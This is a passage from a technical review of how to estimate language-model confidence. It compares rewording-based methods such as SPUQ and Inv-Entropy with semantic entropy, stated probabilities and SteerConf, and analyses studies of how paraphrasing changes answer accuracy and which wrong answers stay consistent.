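The correlation between confidence and accuracy is better evidence, because subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change the correlation. SPUQ had the highest correlation in most of the tests. For GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, SPUQ's correlation was between 0.67 and 0.69. But Gao and colleagues measured accuracy on this set by word overlap with a reference answer, and confidence by word overlap between answers. Long, loosely phrased answers could score low on both, which would raise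 the correlation even if the answers were right.

They report neither AUROC nor selective accuracy, so their results leave open how well SPUQ would work as a filter.

### Inv-Entropy

Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, give a mathematical argument for rewording. If several wordings mean the same thing, they have the same right answer, so a change in the model's answer is a sign of error. The proof covers a smooth function $\hat{f}$ that approximates an unknown true function $f^*$. For small random changes of size $\sigma$ that leave $f^*$ the same,

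$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\mathrm{Var}(\hat{f}) \approx \|\nabla \hat{f}\|^2 \sin^2\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients of the two functions. A large variance therefore means that the output responds to features of the input that should not matter. A small variance guarantees much less. If $\hat{f}$ is wrong by the same amount everywhere, its gradient is right and the variance is close to zero, which is the mathematical counterpart of a stable error.

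Their score, Inv-Entropy, compares the similarities among the reworded questions with the similarities among the answers. The system measures the similarity of every pair of questions and divides each row of the resulting table by its sum, which gives a matrix of probabilities $P_x$. It does the same for the answers to get $P_y$. The uncertainty is

$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{n} p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = (P_y P_x)_{ii}.$$

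Song and colleagues asked the original question and nine paraphrases five times each. They then averaged $H$ over 30 random selections, each containing one answer per version.

With GPT-3.5, Inv-Entropy had the highest AUROC on all five datasets, from 0.70 to 0.79. On TriviaQA it reached 0.79, compared with 0.58 for semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among repeated answers. The gap depends on the temperature. In a separate TriviaQA test with another similarity measure, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.4 increased semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.58 to 0.73 and lowered Inv-Entropy's from 0.87 to 0.81. Repeated answers vary little at a low temperature, so semantic entropy has less disagreement to measure.

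The formula also has a weakness, because the score depends on how loosely the system rewords a question as well as on how much the answers conflict. Suppose a question has five versions and every pair of versions has a similarity of 0.95. $H$ is 1.61 if all five answers agree, and only 1.63 if no two answers have anything in common. With looser rewordings, at a similarity of 0.8, complete disagreement gives 1.71. With perfect paraphrases, $H$ would be 1.61 whatever the answers were.

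This may explain why more varied rewordings worked better. Song and colleagues designed a procedure that replaces key words with related ones and recombines the results, and it consistently gave a higher AUROC than ChatGPT's paraphrases. However, some of its rewordings change the question, such as one that called a golfer who won the British and US Opens a "driver".

### An independent test of 24 methods

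In June 2026, Wang and Zhang published a comparison of 24 ways to estimate confidence from a model's output alone. They tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini on three sets of open-ended questions and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The open-ended sets are TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require several facts) and CoQA (follow-up questions in a conversation about a passage).

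Wang and Zhang used 500 questions from each set and kept another 50 for tuning. All the methods let the model reason step by step. The sampling methods used five generations per question. For SPUQ and Inv-Entropy, these came from the original question and four rewordings. GPT-5.1 judged whether the open-ended answers were right.

Semantic entropy repeats the original question and groups answers that mean the same. Two answers go in the same group if a smaller language model finds that each implies the other. The uncertainty is the entropy of the groups' shares of the answers, calculated as in SenSel's entropy baseline but with groups in place of labels. Five answers split into groups of three, one and one have an entropy of 0.95, while five with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, even if they are all wrong.

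SelfCheckGPT also repeats the question, but it compares the resulting answers with the one the user will see. For each sentence in that answer, a smaller model estimates how likely each of the other answers is to contradict it, and the system averages the estimates.

Asking the model how confident it is takes less computation. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) has the model list candidate answers, including "None of the above", and give each a probability, with the probabilities summing to 1. The candidate with the highest probability becomes the answer. This takes one call, but it is also possible to ask several times, average the probabilities of answers with the same meaning and choose the answer with the highest average.

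SteerConf, by Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SteerConf*, asks the question five times with instructions that range from "very cautious" to "very confident". Each time, the model gives an answer and a confidence. The final score is

$$c = \mu \cdot \kappa_{\text{ans}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \sigma/\mu},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the five confidences, and $\kappa_{\text{ans}}$ is the share of answers that match the most common one. If the stated confidences are 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 and four answers match, the score is 0.51. SteerConf is also a perturbation method, although it changes the instruction about confidence and leaves the question alone.

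The table gives the average AUROC over the four models as a percentage, so 50 is chance level. The number of calls includes the one used to generate the rewordings.

| Method | Calls per question | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CoQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPUQ | 6 | 80.3 | 79.6 | 72.8 | 77.6 |
| Inv-Entropy | 6 | 79.9 | 76.2 | 70.6 | 75.6 |
| Semantic entropy | 6 | 76.8 | 78.2 | 73.3 | 76.1 |
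| SelfCheckGPT | 6 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 76.3 | 78.3 |
| Stated probabilities, one pass | 1 | 77.1 | 78.9 | 75.4 | 77.1 |
| Stated probabilities, five passes | 5 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 79.5 | 82.5 |
| SteerConf | 5 | 83.1 | 85.8 | 78.9 | 82.6 |

With 500 questions per set, the uncertainty of these averages is about one point by a standard approximation. The small differences among the first five methods therefore mean little, but the last two lead by about five points, which is substantial. Both combine the model's own estimate with several answers to the same question, whereas SPUQ, as Wang and Zhang ran it, used agreement alone.

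None of these studies combined rewording the question with having the model state probabilities for several candidate answers. Replacing the five identical passes with five rewordings would add only the call that writes the rewordings, and it would show whether rewording still helps when the model already states these probabilities.

The benchmark also confirms that a method can be better calibrated than others but rank answers worse. Inv-Entropy had the lowest average ECE of the eleven sampling methods, at 12.0%, but also the lowest AUROC. For GPT-5-mini on CoQA, SteerConf had an ECE of 44.0% and SPUQ 7.1%. Wang and Zhang suggest that SteerConf's ECE is high because the model responds too strongly to the most cautious instruction and understates its confidence. SteerConf still had the higher AUROC, at 77.6 compared with 71.6 for SPUQ. That gap could be chance, because GPT-5-mini got only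 about 25 of the 500 questions wrong, but there is no sign that SteerConf's larger calibration error harmed its ranking.

Wang and colleagues saw a similar divergence between AUROC and calibration when they let GPT-4.1 state probabilities that did not have to sum to 1. On open-ended questions, AUROC improved from 0.718 to 0.733, but ECE worsened from 0.100 to 0.175. A developer who tunes a cut-off on labelled data might still prefer the unconstrained probabilities.

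### Where rewording helps

SPUQ did best relative to the other sampling methods with GPT-5-mini on TriviaQA, where its AUROC of 78.6 was the highest of the eleven, ahead of SelfCheckGPT at 72.4 and semantic entropy at 70.8. Having the model state its probabilities in a single pass scored higher, at 83.3. SPUQ also led the sampling methods for GPT-5-mini on HotpotQA and, by 0.1 points, for Qwen3-30B on TriviaQA.

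It did worst with Qwen3-4B on CoQA, where it scored 70.5. Only Inv-Entropy was lower, at 66.4, and the best sampling method reached 77.8.

These comparisons mix the effect of rewording with the effect of how each method compares answers. Semantic embedding uncertainty, another method in the benchmark, is a closer match to SPUQ. It repeats the original question instead of rewording it but, like SPUQ in this test, compares answers by cosine similarity, which measures how close two texts are in a numerical representation of their meaning. The table gives the average AUROC over the four models.

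| Dataset | Repeated question | Reworded question (SPUQ) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.6 | 80.3 | +3.8 |
| HotpotQA | 77.3 | 79.6 | +2.2 |
| CoQA | 75.7 | 72.8 | −2.9 |

Rewording did better than repetition for all four models on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and worse for all four on CoQA. The gain on TriviaQA agrees with the earlier experiment by Cox and colleagues, in which paraphrasing also beat repetition on GPT-3.5. The two methods still don't match exactly, because SPUQ compares each new answer with the original one, while the other method compares all pairs of answers.

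Wang and Zhang attribute the generally lower AUROC on CoQA to its long conversations, which add uncertainty that comparing answers can't fully capture. Rewording may also be less reliable there because a follow-up question such as "How old was she?" depends on what came before, so a paraphrase can easily change whom it refers to. The benchmark doesn't test this explanation.

Cosine similarity may also have lowered SPUQ's score, because two answers that give different dates can still be very close in overall meaning and wording. Four methods that used a model to check whether answers support or contradict each other averaged just over 78, compared with 76.5 and 77.1 for two that relied on cosine similarity. SPUQ reached 77.6 even with cosine similarity, so combining rewording with a check for contradictions might do better than either the current SPUQ or SelfCheckGPT.

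The benchmark put Inv-Entropy at a different disadvantage by using five generations per question, a tenth of the number in the original study. When Song and colleagues asked each of their ten versions of a question only once, AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.74 on TriviaQA and from 0.78 to 0.60 on MMLU, a multiple-choice set. The benchmark is a fair test of Inv-Entropy with few generations, but it probably underestimates the full method.

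The multiple-choice results are the most relevant to classification, but they don't include SPUQ or Inv-Entropy. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 69.2 on TruthfulQA. Stated probabilities scored 79.5 with one pass and 84.4 with five, while SteerConf scored 76.5. The best method, at 85.8, has the model write an argument for each option before it states any probabilities. A flip rate over reworded questions would be easy to compute on this set because the answers are fixed options, but Wang and Zhang didn't report one, so their benchmark doesn't show how SenSel's score would compare with stated probabilities on current models.

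### What the extra calls buy

For 1,000 questions, stated probabilities take 1,000 calls and SPUQ takes about 6,000. SPUQ's extra calls raise average AUROC by less than half a point. Using five calls per question for stated probabilities raises it by more than five points.

The original versions of the rewording methods need more model calls. With five paraphrases, SPUQ needs seven calls: one to write the paraphrases, one to answer the original question and five to answer the paraphrases. The full version of Inv-Entropy needs 51. Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT also need a smaller model to compare the answers, which takes much less compute than another call to a large model.

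Waiting time grows more slowly than the number of calls, because a system can send repeated questions at the same time. SPUQ needs two rounds of calls, one to generate the paraphrases and one to answer them. More samples can also improve the ranking of answers by confidence. In tests on Qwen3-4B, the AUROC of sampling methods generally rose with the number of samples, while that of stated confidence fluctuated without rising steadily.

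The number of calls doesn't fully measure compute, because a single call can contain a lot of reasoning. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, found that DeepSeek R1-32B was regularly overconfident when it answered first and then stated its confidence. Semantic entropy remained reliable, which they attribute to its using more compute. When they forced the model to reason at length before answering, its stated confidence became much more useful, even on simple factual questions.

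A second model that read only this reasoning could reconstruct very similar confidence values. Podolak and Verma suggest that stated confidence may therefore just summarise the alternatives that came up during the reasoning. If so, one long call does some of the same work as several short ones, and a fair comparison should count generated words as well as calls. All the methods in Wang and Zhang's benchmark used step-by-step reasoning, so the strong result for a single pass may not hold for a model that answers immediately.

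### Questions without worked examples

The prompts in these tests contained no worked examples. Song and colleagues added only a request for a short answer to each question. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) prints a version of the stated-probability prompt for mathematics problems that contains only an instruction and the question. The results could therefore differ for in-context learning, where the prompt includes examples.

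Examples usually show the model what form an answer should take. If every example ends in a short name or label, the model's answers will vary less in style, and a system can compare them more reliably. This should help all methods that measure agreement, including SPUQ.

The order of the examples can also bias the answers. Rewording the question doesn't test for this, because the examples stay in the same order for every paraphrase and the answers could all share the same bias. Reordering the examples tests for it directly and doesn't require a model call to write paraphrases.

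Asking the model to state a probability raises a separate difficulty, because the examples would have to include probabilities too. Models tend to favour labels that appear often in their examples, and they might copy confidence values in the same way. If every example had a confidence of 0.9, the model could give 0.9 to every answer, which would make the score useless for ranking them.

Chen and colleagues compared SenSel only with scores from a single prompt's label probabilities, and stated probabilities are still a stronger baseline than those. A direct test would give each of these four models the same worked examples and five calls per question. It would then compare the confidence scores from reordering the examples, rewording the question and repeating the prompt with stated probabilities, using the same answers and the same levels of coverage.

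## Paraphrased questions put to thirteen language models

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave 13 language models several paraphrases of each question and recorded whether each answer was right. They did not build a filter based on paraphrases, but their results show how often paraphrasing changes right answers and how often it changes wrong ones. These rates are enough to calculate how well such a filter would perform, which SPUQ's experiments did not measure. For GPT-4.1, withholding answers to every question with conflicting results would raise accuracy by about one to eight points and leave 10% to 39% of the questions unanswered.

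### How the study worked

The models range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and include six sizes of Qwen-3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The questions came from SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA, and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH-500. All the models used deterministic decoding, so differences between answers should come from the wording rather than random sampling.

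GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. Each request included either a structural tip, such as reordering the clauses, or a tone, such as formal or casual. A paraphrase then had to pass three checks:

1. It shared less than 80% of its words with the original, measured against the shorter of the two texts.
2. GPT-4.1-mini judged that both questions had the same meaning.
3. A smaller model found that each question implied the other, with a score of at least 0.75 in both directions.

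The limit on shared words removes rewordings that are too slight to test anything. The checks on meaning matter because the scoring would count a correct change of answer as instability, a problem that also affected Lu and colleagues' edits. If Tom gives away a third of his 12 apples in the original problem and three apples in the paraphrase, a good model answers 8 and then 9, but the scoring marks the 9 wrong.

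Answers on SimpleQA and TruthfulQA were labelled correct, incorrect or not attempted. Four models acted as judges, and a label counted only if at least three agreed, including both GPT judges. On the mathematics problems, the main labels were right and wrong.

### Steady averages and changing answers

Faghih and colleagues compare the labels a question receives under its different wordings. The mismatch rate is the share of questions where the original wording's label differs from the most common label. A broader measure is the share of questions with at least two different labels. If eight wordings produce correct answers and one produces an incorrect answer, the question counts toward the broader measure, but it counts toward the mismatch rate only if the original wording produced the incorrect answer.

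Average accuracy across the wordings was usually within five points of accuracy on the original wording, and never more than 7.3 points away. But the paper reports conflicting labels on up to 47% of questions and mismatch rates of up to 23%. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1.

| Dataset | Original wording | Average over wordings | Right under all wordings | Right under at least one | Mismatch rate |
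|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 25.0% | 49.2% | 13.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 85.7% | 9.1% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 70.0% | 96.5% | 3.1% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 84.6% | 96.5% | 4.9% |

The changes don't show up in averages because gains and losses cancel out. Qwen-3 1.7B answered 16.9% of TruthfulQA questions correctly, both with the original wording and by majority label, but its mismatch rate was 23.1%. Paraphrasing turned right answers into wrong or missing ones on 5.7% of the questions and did the reverse on another 5.7%. The other half of the mismatches were changes between "incorrect" and "not attempted".

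On SimpleQA, almost all of this model's mismatch is of that kind. The mismatch rate was 21.8%, but the majority label switched between right and not right on only about 1% of questions. A model that sometimes guesses and sometimes declines is inconsistent, but it isn't losing right answers. The same is true of a model that flips between two wrong answers. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano both changed about 19.5% of their labels under one kind of perturbation, but accuracy fell by 6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 8 points for GPT-4.1-Nano.

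Faghih and colleagues treat a right answer under at least one wording as evidence that the model has the knowledge. If so, better phrasing could raise GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA by 11 points. But that phrasing is hard to find. In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) collected nine rewordings of each of 11,469 questions and tested methods for predicting which versions a model would answer correctly. On TriviaQA, a trained text classifier was right about 66% of the time. Llama 3.1 predicted that almost every version would be answered correctly, and fewer than half of those predictions were right.

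### How much of the sensitivity comes from faulty paraphrases

Five annotators checked about 1,250 pairs of questions. They agreed with the automatic checks on 98.0% of the pairs from TruthfulQA, 96.9% from SimpleQA, 94.6% from MATH-500 and 92.4% from GSM8K. Agreement on single pairs is high, but a question with many paraphrases is more likely to include a faulty one. GSM8K questions had 8.44 paraphrases on average. If 7.6% of those are faulty and the faults occur independently, about half of the questions have at least one faulty paraphrase.

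Not every fault changes the answer, and faults probably cluster on questions that are hard to reword. Still, accuracy under all wordings is clearly a fragile measure on this dataset. The pattern of losses also suggests that the paraphrases caused them. All 13 models lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points of average accuracy on GSM8K, whether they started at 63% or 95%. If the models' own weaknesses were the cause, the strongest models should have lost much less. Another possible explanation is that the models had seen the original wording in training.

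Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with a stricter check, in which GPT-5 also had to accept each paraphrase. Agreement with the annotators rose to about 97.7%. The mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1, from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 2.9% to 2.1% for GPT-4o. For GPT-3.5 it stayed at about 13%. They conclude that their findings don't depend on how strict the check is. That is fair for the weaker models, but the stricter check removed between a quarter and a half of the mismatch for the stronger ones. The number of mismatched questions is small, falling from about 30 to 19 for GPT-4.1.

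Other paraphrase studies were less thorough. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) found that two 7-billion-parameter models scored 6 to 10 points lower on paraphrased questions from ARC, a set of school science questions. The study used one paraphrase per question, and manual inspection showed that some paraphrases added or omitted information. Errors by the paraphrasing model may therefore explain part of the drop.

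*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of clinical triage, shows that faulty rewording doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy. Clinicians judged both versions of each case, and the study kept only the cases where their majority verdict stayed the same. On those cases, colourful language still reduced a Qwen model's accuracy on one task from 78.5% to 67.1%, and an uncertain tone reduced GPT-4o's on another from 96.0% to 86.6%. In most comparisons, the drop was nearly as large as it was across all cases.

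Rewordings that suggest an answer should be analyzed separately from paraphrases. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) compared positive and negative versions of 6,614 medical questions, with the same documents supplied each time, and found that the framing could change the responses of the eight models it tested. This sensitivity matters in practice because patients ask leading questions. But the positive and negative versions differ in meaning, so the results should not be included in an estimate of how stable answers are when the meaning stays fixed.

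### How much comes from the scoring

A scoring program can also record a change when the answer is the same. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, describes a patient with a chronic lung disease. The prompt asked for a diagnosis in a structured format with a field called "answer". After synonyms replaced some of the words, the model still named the right disease but labelled the field "My answer is". A program that looks for the original field name would find no answer. When the sentence structure changed instead, the model's answer really did flip, to a wrong diagnosis of fluid in the lungs.

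Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, measured how large the scoring effect can be. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six datasets, and scored the answers both by rigid rules and with a model as judge. The rules either compared the probabilities of the answer options or extracted answers written in a fixed format. On the harder part of ARC, Gemma-2's accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across templates. The standard deviation was 28 points under rigid scoring and half a point with the model judge.

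They conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models. The evidence is strong for average accuracy, but their own human check shows that the correctness of individual answers still changed with the template. For each dataset, annotators scored one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The answers were all right or all wrong on 88% of the SimpleQA questions but on only 52% of those from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Across the six datasets the figure was 73%, so correctness varied on more than a quarter of the questions.

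A filter that compares answers by rigid rules would have the same problem, and fixing the comparison would raise its coverage without reducing its accuracy.

### What a filter would achieve

A filter that answers only when all wordings of a question receive the same label would keep every question the model gets right under all wordings, along with those it gives the same wrong label each time. Its selective accuracy is therefore the share of questions answered correctly under all wordings divided by the share that receive a single label.

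The paper's tables give conflicting values for some of these numbers. The share of GSM8K questions that GPT-4.1 answered correctly under every wording is 70.0% in one table and 87.2% in another. The lower value fits the other results. GPT-4.1 was right under at least one wording on 96.5% of the questions, so the lower value means that 26.5% had both right and wrong answers, which matches the total from the conflict rates used below. The higher value would leave only 9.3% with mixed answers, too few to produce the disagreement the paper reports. With the lower set of figures, the largest share of questions with conflicting labels is 65%, for Qwen-3 0.6B on GSM8K, instead of 47%.

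The conflict rates are available separately for questions that the model got right and did not get right with the original wording. Let $A$ be the original accuracy, and let $u_r$ and $u_w$ be the shares of those two groups with conflicting labels. Then

$$\text{selective accuracy} = \frac{A(1-u_r)}{A(1-u_r) + (1-A)(1-u_w)},$$

and the denominator is the coverage. For GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, $A$ is 0.763, $u_r$ is 0.227 and $u_w$ is 0.542. The filter keeps 58.98% of all questions with right answers and 10.85% without, so its accuracy is 58.98/69.83, or 84.5%.

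Because this filter has only two possible scores, its AUROC is also easy to calculate, as $0.5 + (u_w - u_r)/2$.

| Dataset | Accuracy without a filter | Right answers withheld | Other answers withheld | Coverage | Accuracy with the filter | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 33.9% | 42.1% | 61% | 41.5% | 0.54 |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 22.7% | 54.2% | 70% | 84.5% | 0.66 |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 25.9% | 36.2% | 73% | 94.8% | 0.55 |
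| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 8.1% | 37.5% | 90% | 96.1% | 0.65 |

The filter works poorly on GSM8K. Out of 1,000 questions, it withholds about 22 wrong answers and 243 right ones, some of them only because a paraphrase was faulty. It does best on TruthfulQA, where it withholds 128 wrong or missing answers and 173 right ones. The MATH-500 row is the least reliable, because GPT-4.1 got only eight of the 143 questions wrong and the paper's figures for this dataset still differ by a few questions.

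The results for the factual datasets change when "not attempted" responses are treated more strictly. Users don't need a filter for questions the model has already declined. GPT-4o declined 55.8% of the SimpleQA questions, and many of those refusals were stable. Counting refusals as answers makes the filter appear to lower accuracy from 19.8% to 14.2%.

GPT-4.1 was right on 84.4% of the TruthfulQA questions it attempted. The results don't show how many of its stable failures were refusals, so the filter's effect on this figure can only be given as a range. With the filter, accuracy on attempted questions would be between 84.5% and 97.9%, a gain of anywhere from almost nothing to 13 points. On SimpleQA, the same measure was 43.4% without the filter and would be between 41.5% and 51.3% with it.

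These calculations also use labels that depend on knowing the right answer. A system in use has no such labels and must compare the answers themselves. This should improve its accuracy, because it can detect when two wrong answers differ, whereas the labels mark both as "incorrect". A filter that compares answers would withhold such questions and keep every question answered correctly under all wordings. The table's accuracies before refusals are removed are therefore lower limits for a filter that compares answers accurately, although its coverage would also be lower.

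Faghih and colleagues also compared the numerical answers on GSM8K, which gives some idea of the difference. Two randomly chosen wordings of a question led GPT-4.1 to one right and one wrong answer about 8% of the time, and to two different numbers about 10% of the time. Given the model's average accuracy of 89.7%, a right answer differs from the answer to another wording about 4% of the time, and a wrong answer about 58% of the time, or 39% if only changes in correctness count. A graded flip rate could therefore separate right from wrong answers much better than the table suggests. But some of the wrong answers come from faulty paraphrases. These answers naturally disagree with the rest, so the separation looks better than it would be for the original questions.

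### Voting and self-paraphrasing

A majority vote answers every question with the same compute, but it did little to improve accuracy here. Across the 13 models and four datasets, the majority label was more than one point more accurate than the original answer in 5 of 52 comparisons, and more than one point less accurate in 27. For GPT-4.1, majority voting raised accuracy by 0.1 points on SimpleQA and lowered it by 0.4 to 3.5 points on the other three datasets.

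One reason is that the original wordings were better than the paraphrases on average, especially in mathematics. Another is that the vote was over the labels "correct" and "incorrect". If four wordings produce the right answer and five produce five different wrong answers, "incorrect" wins by five to four. A vote over the answers would choose the right one, so a real system could do somewhat better than these results.

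On a single question, voting across prompts can still correct an answer that filtering would only withhold. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) gives an anatomy example in which Phi-3 Mini chose the wrong option with the original prompt and with one that gave it the role of a physician, but the right option with three other prompts.

Faghih and colleagues also tried self-paraphrasing, where the model writes several versions of the question and then gives one answer based on all of them. This needs only one call. They tested it with seven models on part of SimpleQA and report that it improved performance for six. For those six, the share of right answers rose, but so did the share of wrong answers.

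| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Accuracy on attempted questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2%, 12.3% | 39.5%, 68.2% | 19%, 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4%, 41.8% | 50.0%, 50.2% | 44%, 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9%, 18.4% | 25.5%, 18.9% | 45%, 49% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 4.0%, 5.8% | 39.2%, 54.0% | 9%, 10% |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 1.0%, 2.0% | 3.7%, 10.8% | 21%, 16% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.5%, 1.1% | 2.4%, 21.8% | 17%, 5% |
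| Qwen-3 8B | 2.7%, 4.0% | 48.3%, 76.3% | 5%, 5% |

Self-paraphrasing mainly led most of the models to guess more. GPT-3.5 gave about nine additional wrong answers for each additional right one. GPT-4o, the only model the paper counts as getting worse, attempted fewer questions but got a larger share of them right. For a system that is supposed to abstain when unsure, this is arguably the second-best result in the table, behind GPT-4.1, which gave more right answers with almost no increase in wrong ones.

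### Larger models and longer reasoning

The six Qwen-3 models allow a cleaner comparison of model sizes, and each can run with or without long reasoning before answering. The table gives mismatch rates in per cent, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Parameters | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9.1, 28.4 | 21.9, 20.0 | 17.7, 12.5 | 23.3, 11.5 |
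| 1.7 billion | 21.8, 13.7 | 23.1, 17.7 | 11.4, 7.2 | 11.9, 1.6 |
| 4 billion | 20.3, 18.8 | 19.0, 10.9 | 5.7, 3.8 | 7.3, 3.0 |
| 8 billion | 16.3, 20.2 | 15.7, 8.0 | 4.8, 2.8 | 8.4, 2.2 |
| 14 billion | 16.3, 19.2 | 11.7, 9.9 | 3.3, 3.1 | 5.6, 2.9 |
| 32 billion | 15.0, 20.5 | 13.7, 9.5 | 4.1, 3.1 | 6.2, 2.1 |

Larger models are generally more stable, though most of the improvement comes before 14 billion parameters. Reasoning lowered the mismatch rate for every model size on TruthfulQA and both mathematics sets. On SimpleQA, it raised the rate for four of the six sizes, including the three largest, but this increase isn't visible in the paper's average over the four datasets. A plausible explanation is that reasoning can correct a calculation but can't supply a fact that the model doesn't know. The smallest model's low rate on SimpleQA without reasoning doesn't show that it is reliable,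 since the model declined 90% of the questions and got none right.

Reasoning can also be a better use of computation than filtering. On TruthfulQA, the filter would raise Qwen-3 32B's accuracy from 65.2% to 68.4% but leave about a third of the questions unanswered. With reasoning and no filter, the model's accuracy was 81.8%, although that run covered 275 questions instead of 388. Combining reasoning with the filter would raise accuracy to 88.5%, with 79% of the questions answered.

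*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect of model size in 50 open models. Fine-tuning on instructions and adding worked examples to the prompt also reduced sensitivity. Tests that use questions without examples may therefore overstate how unstable a model's answers are during in-context learning.

Their measure estimates how much each combination of words contributes to the model's score for an answer. Even when a small change to the template left the answer the same, 60% to 80% of the important contributions changed greatly in size or reversed direction. An answer that stays the same under a few rewordings could therefore still be close to changing, and a flip rate of 0 would not reveal this.

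### Tests on newer models

The newest commercial model that Faghih and colleagues tested is GPT-4.1, which is well behind current ones. Paraphrasing hurts some newer models very little. Romanou and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 0.38 points over six multiple-choice benchmarks, while GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 5.66. Typos and other changes to words lowered their scores more, by 6.49 and 9.32 points respectively. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers note that wordings produced by a language model may be easier for other models than wordings written by people.

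Moral verdicts also changed little under paraphrasing in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026). Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each gave the same verdict for both wordings in at least nine of ten paraphrase pairs, but ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

Language models are much less accurate on logical rewordings than on ordinary paraphrases. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 questions in five versions each. One version uses the passive voice, and others add two negations or replace "if P then Q" with "if not Q then not P". The models each answered between 94% and 100% of questions correctly in both the original and the passive version. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but got all five versions right for only 60.3%.

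A filter that withheld every answer that was inconsistent across the five versions would discard right answers to at least 38.6% of the questions to catch errors on at most 1.1%. The rewordings are logically equivalent to the original question or exactly reverse its answer, but they are harder to understand. They test whether the model can handle negation, which has little to do with whether it answered the original question correctly.

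Reasoning had mixed effects here too. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's share of fully correct questions to 85.4%, while GPT-5.4's share stayed at 86.6%. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 did much better on nested negation but much worse on questions about "all" and "some", where it wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250.

High similarity between answers can also be misleading. Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, asked 15 questions about bird flu 30 times each, then 30 times in each of five framings that asked for different styles of reasoning. The average similarity between answers was 0.93 to 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5 scored higher across framings than across repetitions of one prompt. But the score across framings averages the 30 answers to each framing before comparing framings, which removes much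 of the variation that the repetition score includes. The study did not check whether any answer was right, so a model that repeated the same mistake would score just as well.

Irrelevant text can change answers even when the question's wording stays the same. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed thousands of nonsense words before benchmark questions. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any of four datasets. But its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of the questions fell by 4 to 12 points, after correction for random variation between runs. Different models changed on different questions, so a list of fragile questions made for one model can't be reused for another.

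Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a model's uncertainty on the plain question, measured by how often its repeated answers were right, predicted the effect of the added text. Uncertainty correlated modestly with the size of the change (0.21 when they used separate samples for the two quantities) and almost not at all with its direction. Uncertain answers were more likely to change, but about as likely to improve as to get worse.

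## Wrong answers that do not change

A sensitivity filter can withhold only answers that change under perturbation. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often models repeat the same wrong answer and how well existing detectors catch it. Larger models made fewer errors overall but about as many of these repeated errors, and every type of detector did worse on them than on other errors.

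For each question, they took the model's answer under greedy decoding, then asked the question 15 more times at a temperature of 0.5. A wrong answer counts as a "self-consistent error", or repeated error, if all 15 new answers mean the same as the original. All other wrong answers are inconsistent errors.

### Model size and repeated errors

The questions came from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The nine models were five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four Llama models, from 1 to 70 billion. Inconsistent errors fell sharply with model size, while repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly.

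The invented example below shows how this affects a filter. Both models answer 1,000 questions, and the filter is as good as resampling allows, withholding every inconsistent error and no right answers.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 800 |
| Inconsistent errors | 300 | 90 |
| Repeated errors | 100 | 110 |
| Share of errors that the filter catches | 75% | 45% |
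| Accuracy without the filter | 60% | 80% |
| Accuracy with the filter | 86% | 88% |

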